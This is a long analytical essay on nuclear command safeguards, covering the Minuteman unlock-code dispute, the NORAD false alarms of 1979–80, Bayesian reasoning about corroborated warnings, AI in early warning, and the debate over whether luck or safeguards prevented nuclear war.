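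In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the locks to eight zeros. When he was a launch officer in the early 1970s, the checklist he used required crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. He thought the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks delaying a wartime launch order.

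The House Armed Services Committee later asked the military whether this was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile, as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the military added that launching requires codes that are not stored in the control centres.

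Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. In the technical manual for June 1973, the normal setting for the eight code wheels was 00000000. The launch checklist had a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 described a programme to remove the enable code from the launch centres and send it to crews in the launch order instead. A step for inserting an unlock code first appeared in the manual for March 1978.

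The evidence favours Blair. The Air Force could not have removed the code from the launch centres in 1977 unless crews had kept it there before, so its statement about codes stored elsewhere fits only the later period. The manual gives zeros as the setting "under normal conditions", which does not by itself prove that the wheels stayed at zero during a launch. That claim also depends on Blair's memory and on the absence of any step for changing the wheels. Even if he was wrong about the digits, crews before 1977 did not need a code from outside to unlock their missiles.

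Bellovin credits Blair's warnings to Congress for the change, but the official history says Strategic Air Command made it so that one officer could sleep on duty. Letting one officer sleep weakened the two-person rule, and the new code compensated for that. Blair explains that the command was cutting crews to save money, so the remaining crews had to work more often.

Blair called the Minuteman device a PAL, but Bellovin (2004) pointed out in *Re*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that a PAL is inside the weapon, while the Minuteman lock controlled the missile. The lock would not have stopped someone who had removed the warhead.

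### Choosing people who will turn the key

The Air Force screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. Wiese explains that it removes people who might launch without an order and also those "less likely to turn keys when ordered". An officer who asks Major Hering's question about the president's sanity may therefore never reach a launch centre. Screening lowers the risk of an unauthorised launch, but it also removes some of the people most likely to delay or refuse an ordered one. It need not remove officers who would question a suspicious message, since checking messages is part of the job.

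It does not catch all misconduct either. In 2014 an investigation into drug use by missile officers uncovered cheating on their monthly certification exams, and the Air Force withdrew the certification of 92 officers, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Cheating on an exam is far less serious than an unauthorised launch, but the scandal shows that officers who are supposed to check one another can break the same rule together.

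Crews practise launching in a simulator every month. They also rehearse in real launch centres. Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* describes a crew in Wyoming simulating key turns in February 2016. The squadron that runs the airborne backup launches a missile by key turn once a year and simulates launches twice a year, UK Defence Journal reports. These tests are good evidence that the equipment works and that crews know the steps. They provide little evidence that crews would be willing to launch in a war, because the officers know that nobody will die in a test. The Air Force does not appear to have published figures on how often crews hesitate or refuse. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a fictional officer refuses to launch during a surprise test, and the military replaces the crews with a computer.

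### A valid order based on a false warning

Codes and locks will not stop a launch that a president orders after believing a false alarm, because the codes will be genuine. The second officer and second crew will have no more information than the first officer and crew. A 1975 RAND study listed by the National Security Archive estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

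A valid code does not prove to a crew that the president gave the order. Blair wrote in his 2008 letter that military commanders hold all the codes that authenticate orders and unlock missiles, and that the military spread them widely so that an attack on the leadership could not prevent retaliation. That fear was reasonable, since declassified studies described in Blair (2014) concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Presidents had also given some senior officers conditional authority to launch.

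### Which devices need a person

| Device | What blocks a launch | If software replaced the crews |
|---|---|---|
| Separated keys | An officer withholds a key | Two copies of one program would respond alike to the same order |
| Votes from two centres | Too few crews agree | Still protects against one faulty machine, but not against a shared error |
| PAL or unlock code | The code is missing | Works as before, provided the software does not already hold the code |
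| Dual key | One government withholds consent | Works only if each government still controls its own key |
| Warheads in separate storage | Moving and fitting them takes time | Works as before |
| Personnel screening | Unreliable people never join a crew | Engineers would have to test the software instead |

Only the first two rows depend directly on a crew's doubt. The dual key depends on doubt in two capitals, while codes and storage work even if everyone in the launch centre wants to fire.

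Fletcher's committee was already worried about automation in 1961. Earlier safety rules for nuclear weapons had mostly governed how people behaved, but a computer network now linked fifty Minuteman missiles, and engineers could hardly analyse all the ways it might fail. Its designers worked to extremely low probabilities of accidental launch, but the committee thought these figures meant very little because the chance that the designers had overlooked the worst kind of failure was much higher. Blair later found a warning in the 1962 crew manual that one type of alarm meant about half the conditions for launch were already in place, so one more error could start the countdown. In such cases, he wrote, a security team would park a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile if the lid opened.

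The committee considered stationing one or more people beside every silo to switch on the missile's firing circuits only after a valid order. The Air Force's missile division objected that this would double operating costs over five years. The committee settled for switches in the launch centres, connected to the silos by cable. If an explosion cut the cable, the switch at the silo would move to the armed position, because the designers did not want one blast to disable ten missiles.

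## Corroboration rules in missile warning

The United States also tries to catch false alarms before they can lead to a valid launch order. Its main method is a corroboration rule, which requires independent sources to agree before anyone believes a warning. In November 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's computers showed American command posts that large numbers of Soviet missiles were coming. Both times, officers soon realized the reports were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Software could make that check, but it would have more trouble handling a fault nobody had foreseen, deliberate deception by an enemy, or judging how likely an attack was in the first place.

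### Heat and radar echoes

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the false alarms, called the cross-check between heat-sensing satellites and radars a fundamental feature of the system. It works because different things fool the two kinds of sensor. The sunlit clouds that may have fooled the Soviet satellite in 1983 would have produced no radar track. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012), which an infrared satellite would not have detected.

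In a real attack, the evidence would arrive in a predictable order. Satellites would report the launches first. Coastal radars would pick up submarine missiles within minutes, and the northern radars would pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later. In 1980 the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon command centre and its backup in Maryland. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which combined all the data and sent the result to the other three posts. Officers at those posts could therefore compare NORAD's result with data that had not passed through its computers.

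When a signal looked doubtful, the four posts held a missile display conference. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine ones in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Another 78 in the first period and 69 in the second concerned possible threats to North America, or about one every four days. A more serious signal led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers and started steps to protect the forces. The posts held four of these in the eighteen months. They had never held a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

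Real objects in the sky set off two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, the military aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

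Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands in March 1980 included one missile whose possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The missiles were real, so agreement between satellites and radars would not have been reassuring, because it could not show why they were fired. The Soviet Union carried out 50 to 60 test launches a year.

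### Training data on 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, warning displays showed a full-scale Soviet attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Wright writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that earlier false warnings had been much less convincing. This one was convincing because it was a test scenario that had somehow passed from software for testing NORAD's computers into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls that a distortion. Investigators could never reproduce the failure.

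Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum, enclosed an explanation from Defense Secretary Harold Brown. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles in flight, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally. Brown wrote that officers had judged the threat false in under six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, an Air Force history note, gives eight minutes and reports that the test data had been on the system for three minutes.

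By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, says only that Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning. Brown told President Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher alert. He had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he was writing within two weeks of the alarm. His account is compatible with Forden's if a preliminary warning did not count as an alert measure.

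Brown also told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. The following March, test data twice reached the warning system as real data, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a radar's computer treated a simulated missile as a real one. The next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. A general was monitoring each test, and no forces reacted. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site that cost $16 million.

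### The failed chip of June 1980

The next serious alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. This timeline comes mainly from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense report that Brown sent to Carter four days later.

| Time since first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | Bomber and tanker crews receive orders to board and start engines |
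| 6 minutes | The same display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon afterwards | The display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
| Later | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
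| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers disbelieved the warning because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different figures. Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

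A 46-cent chip had apparently failed in a device that packaged NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly sent the other posts attack messages, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, to check that its lines were open. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so the other posts received false warnings. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and showed no missiles. At the time, NORAD could not see what its equipment was sending to the other posts.

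Recognising the error did not end the alert. The Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack, but calling it triggered other procedures, and the aircraft in the Pacific took off. On 6 June NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. NORAD had installed an automatic check after the first alarm, but it did not catch the second.

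Brzezinski may have come within a minute of waking Carter on 3 June 1980. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Just before Brzezinski was due to ring the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had seen nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because the November alarm happened in the morning, not at night. If Gates is right about the calls, the White House heard about the warning before it heard about the officers' doubts.

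The senators concluded that the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war, but the GAO, Congress's auditor, said in 1985 testimony that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions can be accurate, since starting bomber engines is far from launching an attack but still puts more nuclear forces in motion. After the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev had protested to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

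### What a second alarm adds

The simple formula for how far to believe a Soviet alarm assumed a system that never missed an attack. Bayes' rule allows for misses too. Let *p* be the chance, before any alarm, that an attack begins in a particular hour, *d* the chance that a sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm in an hour without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

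*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If, for example, *p* is one in a million, *d* is 99 percent and *f* is one in 1,000, a single alarm has about a 0.1 percent chance of being real.

If a second sensor with the same record also raises an alarm, and the two make errors independently, the chance of a real attack rises from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent. This is because both would raise a false alarm in the same hour only once in a million hours, which is about as often as a real attack would set off both.

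Shared errors weaken this check, as they do the two-person rule. If a shared fault makes both sensors appear to report an attack in one hour out of 10,000, joint false alarms become about a hundred times more common, and the chance that two alarms mean a real attack falls to about 1 percent. Such a fault would occur roughly every 14 months. NORAD staff told Hart and Goldwater that their computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, although few of those errors would have looked like simultaneous alarms from both sensors.

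In a crisis, the chance of an attack in a given hour might be one in 1,000 before any alarm sounds. A single alarm then has about a 50 percent chance of being real.

| What the sensors report | Calm hour | Crisis hour |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, nothing known yet from the other sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| One alarm, but the other sensor should have seen the attack and did not | 0.001% | 1% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
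| Two alarms, with the shared fault possible | 1% | 91% |

When a working sensor detects no missiles, that is very strong evidence against an attack, even in a crisis. Such evidence showed that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false, and Forden and colleagues argue that the most important service of early-warning satellites has been to show that nobody had launched missiles. However, a radar detecting nothing means little until a real missile would have had time to rise into its view.

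### Turning an officer's doubt into rules

Checking whether sensors agree is the easiest part of an officer's judgement to write as a rule. In June 1980, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commands not to raise their readiness on computer-generated warnings unless data direct from the sensors confirmed the threat. Until then, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. Under the new order, he had to compare the computer warning with the sensor data under most conditions, a check that a program could do faster. NORAD also added software that traced each message to make sure the output matched the input.

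A rule that judges a warning by the size of the reported attack is simple to program but hard to get right. Petrov distrusted a report of five missiles because he expected a real attack to be much larger. A program that applied his reasoning would have rated the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as more credible, because the displays showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. It might also dismiss a small attack meant to kill the country's leaders.

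Software should be better than people at remembering a system's history, but it needs records to work from, and repairs make old records less useful. On 28 May 1980, six days before the June alarms began, the same fault had put 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's display and 9,000 on the backup centre's. The false figures lasted about six seconds, and nobody raised an alert. A program could have marked NORAD's messages as suspect from then on. But NORAD had kept no records of computer-generated false warnings before June, so the program would have had little earlier history to use. After 6 June NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which had its own unknown ways of failing.

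Programmers could include political context by raising the prior probability of an attack when countries mobilise or break off talks. The calculation is easy once someone has chosen the numbers.

### Unforeseen faults, deception and the prior

The automatic check that failed on 6 June was built by people who had seen the fault three days earlier. A check for a fault that nobody has seen is even harder to write. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) stated that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

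General rules work better than lists of known faults. A program that compares NORAD's result with data straight from the sensors can catch an error that arises between them without knowing the cause, but not an error that affects both routes. An officer might still notice something odd and telephone someone. After the June alarms, the command posts kept special voice lines open to warn one another quickly about false displays. But people also follow procedures, and Strategic Air Command's officers sent the crews to their aircraft on 6 June even though the same fault had put false warnings on the same display three days before.

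Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. An enemy might send false warnings until the defenders learned to ignore them. An enemy who knew that two sensors had to agree could try to blind just one. Anyone who wanted to provoke a launch would have to deceive both. Officers can also be tricked this way, but an enemy with a copy of the software could rehearse against it as often as he liked.

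The prior is harder to choose because no country has ever attacked the United States with nuclear missiles, so there is no frequency to measure. One in a million per hour comes to almost 1 percent a year, and one in 1,000 per hour comes to about 2.4 percent a day. Reasonable people could disagree by a factor of ten or more, and that disagreement can matter more than a large improvement in the sensors.

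Officers must also have some sense of how likely an attack is, but they rarely state it as a number. Writing this prior estimate into software would let others inspect and debate it before a crisis. But if the estimate rose whenever the other side raised its readiness, two countries with such programs could each respond to the other's precautions, as people feared might happen during Able Archer. Both sides would then become more willing to believe a false alarm, even if each program followed its rule correctly.

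### The cost of waiting for agreement

Waiting for a radar to confirm a missile from Russia could use up about a third of its flight time. The proportion could be larger for submarine-launched missiles, which arrive much sooner, although coastal radars can also detect them sooner.

Requiring agreement also means missing more attacks. At the detection rate in the example, two sensors would both detect the same attack 98 percent of the time, so the rule would miss one attack in 50. A system that accepted a warning from either sensor would miss only one in 10,000, but it would also accept about 2,000 times as many false alarms as one that required agreement. These figures assume that the sensors miss attacks and raise false alarms independently of each other.

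False alarms can make a missed attack more likely. In his report on the June alarms, Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

An enemy would probably attack the sensors early. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts, after which the warning of a real attack might never be corroborated. A rule could treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, but equipment also fails in peacetime, so a power cut could help to confirm a false alarm. In 1981 the GAO was still urging NORAD to install a reliable power supply for its warning computers.

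The standard of proof for a warning should depend on the action it would trigger. Strategic Air Command no longer kept its bombers in the air, so it started their engines at the slightest warning to keep an attack from catching them on the ground. If losing the bombers would be at least 1,000 times as bad as a needless alert, then even a 0.1 percent chance of attack justifies starting the engines. If a mistaken launch would be 1,000 times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, the chance of attack would have to be about 99.9 percent to justify launching. In the table, only two independent alarms during a crisis bring the probability of attack close to that figure, and allowing for a possible shared fault lowers it to 91 percent.

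### AI in early warning

Developers are trying to use AI to reduce false alarms. According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that judges from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. Other proposed tools would compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. These tools would lower *f* in the example, and spotting broken sensors could also expose some shared faults. They would probably work best on errors that resemble past ones. The simulated attack of November 1979 would have been harder to catch because it imitated a real one, and comparing it with the raw sensor data would still have been the better check.

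In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Such a system could help an officer who has too many screens to watch. But if the officer sees sensor data only through that system, one error in it could make independent sensors seem to agree. The command posts avoided that problem in 1979 and 1980 because they had separate data to compare with NORAD's. Agahi, drawing on a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also warns that AI assessments could influence decisions while leaving out important information or uncertainty. A program may detect a launch well without accounting for the political situation that would help explain it.

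Keeping an officer in the process is not enough if the officer has only the program's assessment to go on, and automation bias could discourage even an officer with other data from consulting it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls on every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. Fail-safe reviews are regular, independent examinations of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but the organisation argues that neither assumption may hold for AI.

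The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest some tests for such a review. Inspectors could feed a realistic false attack into the combined display and see whether officers still check the original sensor data. They could also disconnect a radar without notice and see whether the software reports a fault or an attack. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. Inspectors could check whether software keeps these tasks separate too, since a mistake in a program that does both could affect both the assessment and the recommended response.

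## Safeguards or luck: what the record can prove

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended without a launch because officers could check NORAD's computers against independent sensors. That safeguard seems to have worked, yet some scholars credit luck for much of the world's escape from nuclear war. The two sides often describe the same events in similar terms, so luck needs a definition. An outcome is lucky if it depended on something nobody controlled and could easily have gone the other way. Armed Forces Journal's *Luck in war*, which borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, likewise treats luck as another word for contingency.

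Nobody planned for Petrov to be on duty on the night of his alarm, since he was replacing a sick colleague. But the world was lucky to have him there only if the colleague would probably have confirmed the alarm and war would probably have followed. The radars that contradicted NORAD's display were not luck, because the system's designers intended them as a check.

### The case for luck

Lewis and colleagues credit several escapes to people who departed from protocol. If the rules required an officer to act on a warning and he did not, what followed cannot be credited to the rules. Judgement is also harder to fix than a faulty device, which engineers can redesign after an accident. Lewis and colleagues ask how long such caution can last, and whether it holds in every country with nuclear weapons.

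Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argued more broadly that people overestimate how well anyone can control a nuclear crisis. He challenged the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into being careful. Much of his new evidence comes from France, where he found some of the sources of overconfidence to be particularly acute. If the weapons do not reliably produce fear, one leader's caution in a crisis is weak evidence that another leader will be cautious in a later one.

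A flight over the Arctic on 27 October 1962 fits the definition of luck better than most famous cases. Hellman recounts in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that Charles Maultsby, an American U-2 pilot, lost his way and flew deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Because of the Cuban missile crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that each pilot's discipline was the only control left on those missiles. Maultsby left Soviet airspace before the two groups of fighters met, so nobody knows whether that discipline would have held.

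The journalist Eric Schlosser found that the handling of the weapons themselves also depended on chance. His book *Command and Control* (2013) describes a bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. The Pentagon has long counted no more than 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, but Schlosser said in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) that the list contains errors and leaves out key events. Lewis and colleagues, citing Schlosser, also write that a 1955 Army report accepted a 1 in 125 risk of an atomic bomb going off by accident.

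These were accidents, though, and an accidental explosion on American soil would not necessarily have started a war. The switch at Goldsboro also worked, so people who credit safeguards can count it as a success. Schlosser can reply that nobody meant the switch to be the only thing preventing an explosion.

### The case for safeguards

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the world had not survived them by luck. He judged that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were careful and responsible. A war would have required a series of failures, and a defender of this view can point out that in most incidents the series stopped early. The defender can also count each false alarm that officers checked and dismissed within minutes as a case where the procedure worked.

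Even the people who managed the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. According to estimates collected in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022), President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said one in 100, and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman warns that participants sometimes had reasons to play down or exaggerate the danger. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) questions how serious the threat really was, but finds it sobering that Kennedy would start a confrontation while believing war was that likely.

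Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is more concerned with the harm caused by alarm. He writes that American fears about the spread of nuclear weapons have led to threats of coercion and even preventive war, while the danger of a global thermonuclear war has fallen enormously. His archival research also persuaded him that officials almost always carry out the president's decisions on war and peace, which suggests firmer control than the accidents Schlosser describes do.

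But Gavin does not claim to know that safeguards kept the peace. Historians still disagree about what caused the First World War after reading millions of pages about it, and he thinks a war that never happened is even harder to explain. His doubt applies equally to Tertrais and Pelopidas. Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) argues that deterrence explains only part of the record.

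Tertrais, like Lewis and colleagues, gives human judgement much of the credit, but they disagree about how close the incidents came. Chatham House (2022) acknowledged in a follow-up study that there is much debate about what counts as a near miss. An underlying question is whether most trained officers would also have held back. If so, their prudence is itself a safeguard that armed forces can select and train for.

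### How organisations hide and mislearn from accidents

The case for safeguards is stronger if armed forces find their mistakes and correct them. Sagan tested that idea in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by comparing two theories against the record of accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces. High reliability theory holds that a well-run organisation can handle dangerous technology safely through backups, training and learning from errors. Normal accidents theory, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and leave people little time to step in. Sagan thought normal accidents theory fitted the evidence better.

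In one of his more absurd cases, on 25 October 1962, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to trigger the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

Backups could also create dangers. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, which is what commanders would have expected in an attack.

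Sagan also explained why organisations fail to learn from such events. People who report a mistake may get the blame for it, so they have reason to stay quiet or give a flattering account. Secrecy keeps other units from hearing about it. Commanders can also read a narrow escape as proof that the system works. On 28 October 1962 a radar crew in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida, because a test tape was running just as a satellite came into view. Test data got into the live warning system again in November 1979, and twice more the following March.

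Armed forces sometimes learn from their failures. NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate site, and the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air after the Thule crash. Sagan's evidence comes from one unusually open country, and none of these incidents led to war. His evidence shows that official records understate how often things go wrong, but not how close any one failure came to causing a war.

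### Why survival is weak evidence

The absence of nuclear war after past near misses seems to be only slight evidence for safeguards rather than luck. Suppose there have been ten near misses and each had a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If each had only a 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of survival would be about 90 percent. Survival therefore shifts the odds towards the 1 percent estimate by a factor of 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6. Someone who initially thought the 10 percent estimate four times as likely as the 1 percent estimate would still favour it afterwards, by roughly three to two.

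The number of near misses greatly affects what the record can prove. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists sixty incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war.

| Near misses | Chance of surviving all at 10% risk each | Chance of surviving all at 1% risk each | Shift towards the 1% view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 2.6 times |
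| 13, as in Lewis and colleagues | 25% | 88% | 3.5 times |
| 60, as in Baum and colleagues | 0.2% | 55% | About 300 times |

Survival nearly rules out a 10 percent risk in each of the sixty incidents. Hardly anyone would claim that much risk for all of them, since the list includes the 2018 false alert in Hawaii. So the case for luck has to rest on a few very dangerous events. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounts for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence.

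He also argues that near misses contain information that survival alone does not. Until July 2000 the supersonic airliner Concorde had never had a fatal crash, which made it look like the safest plane in the world. But its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10 percent of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash in 2000 began the same way, so an analyst who had studied the earlier failures could have seen the danger in advance. Nuclear near misses are harder to use because engineers can count burst tyres, but nobody has a list of the officers who received a convincing false warning and what each of them did.

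### Which near misses people hear about

The known near misses are a biased sample. An incident that ended in a large nuclear war might have left nobody to record it. Among the other incidents, refusals are more likely to be reported than obedience, because an officer who rejects a false warning may become famous, while one who passes it on has good reason to keep quiet if his superiors catch the mistake. The mistaken Soviet alert order of the 1970s is a rare case in which obedience is on record too.

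The way researchers choose cases also limits what the record can prove. Lewis and colleagues left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they were studying how human factors such as prudent judgement had prevented nuclear use, and they thought deliberate hedging by both sides had driven that crisis. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a list chosen that way cannot show how often judgement, rather than something else, prevents war. None of their thirteen cases involves France, China or North Korea. They warn against treating a lack of reported incidents as a sign of safety, and note that Britain and the United States attract more scrutiny partly because they release more information.

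Selection can make the record look worse as well as better. A dramatic version of an event tends to spread more widely than its correction. Baum and colleagues, for example, write that Russia nearly launched nuclear weapons in response to a Norwegian rocket in 1995, although Podvig doubts the familiar story behind that claim.

Selecting famous cases can also distort an estimate directly. For the confrontation at Pristina airport, Hellman suggests a rough starting figure of 50 percent for the chance that the British general would have agreed with the American one, because one of the two senior officers thought the action worth the risk. Two officers are a tiny sample, and the case became famous because one of them refused.

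### The argument from observers

Baum and colleagues also raise a stranger selection effect, citing a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković and others. A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to count it, so anyone who looks back will find a past without one. On this argument, people would find the same clean record whether the risk had been high or low, so the record would be no evidence of safety. The factor of 2.6 in the first example would then fall to 1.

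One objection is that few nuclear wars would kill everyone. Lewis and colleagues cite research in which smoke from even a limited war puts up to two billion people at risk of starvation, but billions would still be alive to look back on it. If a disaster in the first example would have left half as many people to look back on it, survival would still favour the 1 percent view by a factor of about 1.8.

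Another objection comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed a hit, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. People who lived through 1962 are in much the same position. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues more generally, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates made from the historical record. A defender of the original argument could answer that the prisoner existed before the shots, while people born after 1962 owe their existence partly to the outcome. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases.

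The dispute hardly matters for ten near misses, because it changes the estimate by at most a factor of 2.6. It matters much more for estimates that treat decades without a nuclear war as strong evidence that the yearly risk is low.

### Published estimates

The simplest way to estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war is to divide the number of past nuclear wars by the number of years. Baum and colleagues counted one, the Second World War, in 72 years. They reject the result because that war began before anyone had nuclear weapons and ended when only one country did. Most researchers instead break the route to war into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) does this for wars that begin when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Hellman considers a wider range of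 routes. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) quotes a figure from the forecaster Nate Silver.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | A crisis like Cuba that ends in full-scale war | 0.02% to 0.5% | The last two steps, which have never happened |
| Hellman, since 2021 | Any major nuclear war | About 1% (0.33% to 3%) | The danger of a crisis like Cuba |
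| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US–Russian war through a false alarm | From under 0.1% to several percent | Whether leaders would believe a false alarm in calm times |
| Silver, in Katzenstein | Large-scale nuclear war | About 0.35% | His own judgement |

Hellman's 2008 model multiplies four numbers to estimate the annual risk of full-scale nuclear war. He counted three events in about fifty years that could have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three did. He then assumed a 10 to 50 percent chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that a first use would grow into full-scale war. These two ranges account for all of the spread in his result. Hellman has since lowered the bottom of the range for first use to 1 percent, which would cut his lowest estimate from 0.02 to 0.002 percent a year. Baum and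 colleagues add that the first two numbers are uncertain too, because slightly different luck could have produced one starting event or five.

Hellman reaches his newer estimate by ruling out higher and lower ones. If the risk of a major nuclear war were 10 percent a year, the chance of going sixty years without one would be only one in 400, so he thinks 10 percent is too high. This step treats survival as evidence, so someone who fully accepted the argument from observers could not use it. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, the world would last about 1,000 years before such a war. Hellman expects about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time and doubts that the world would survive them all, which leaves him with 1 percent. Even his lower figure of a third of a percent a year would add up to a 25 percent chance of such a war over an 85-year life.

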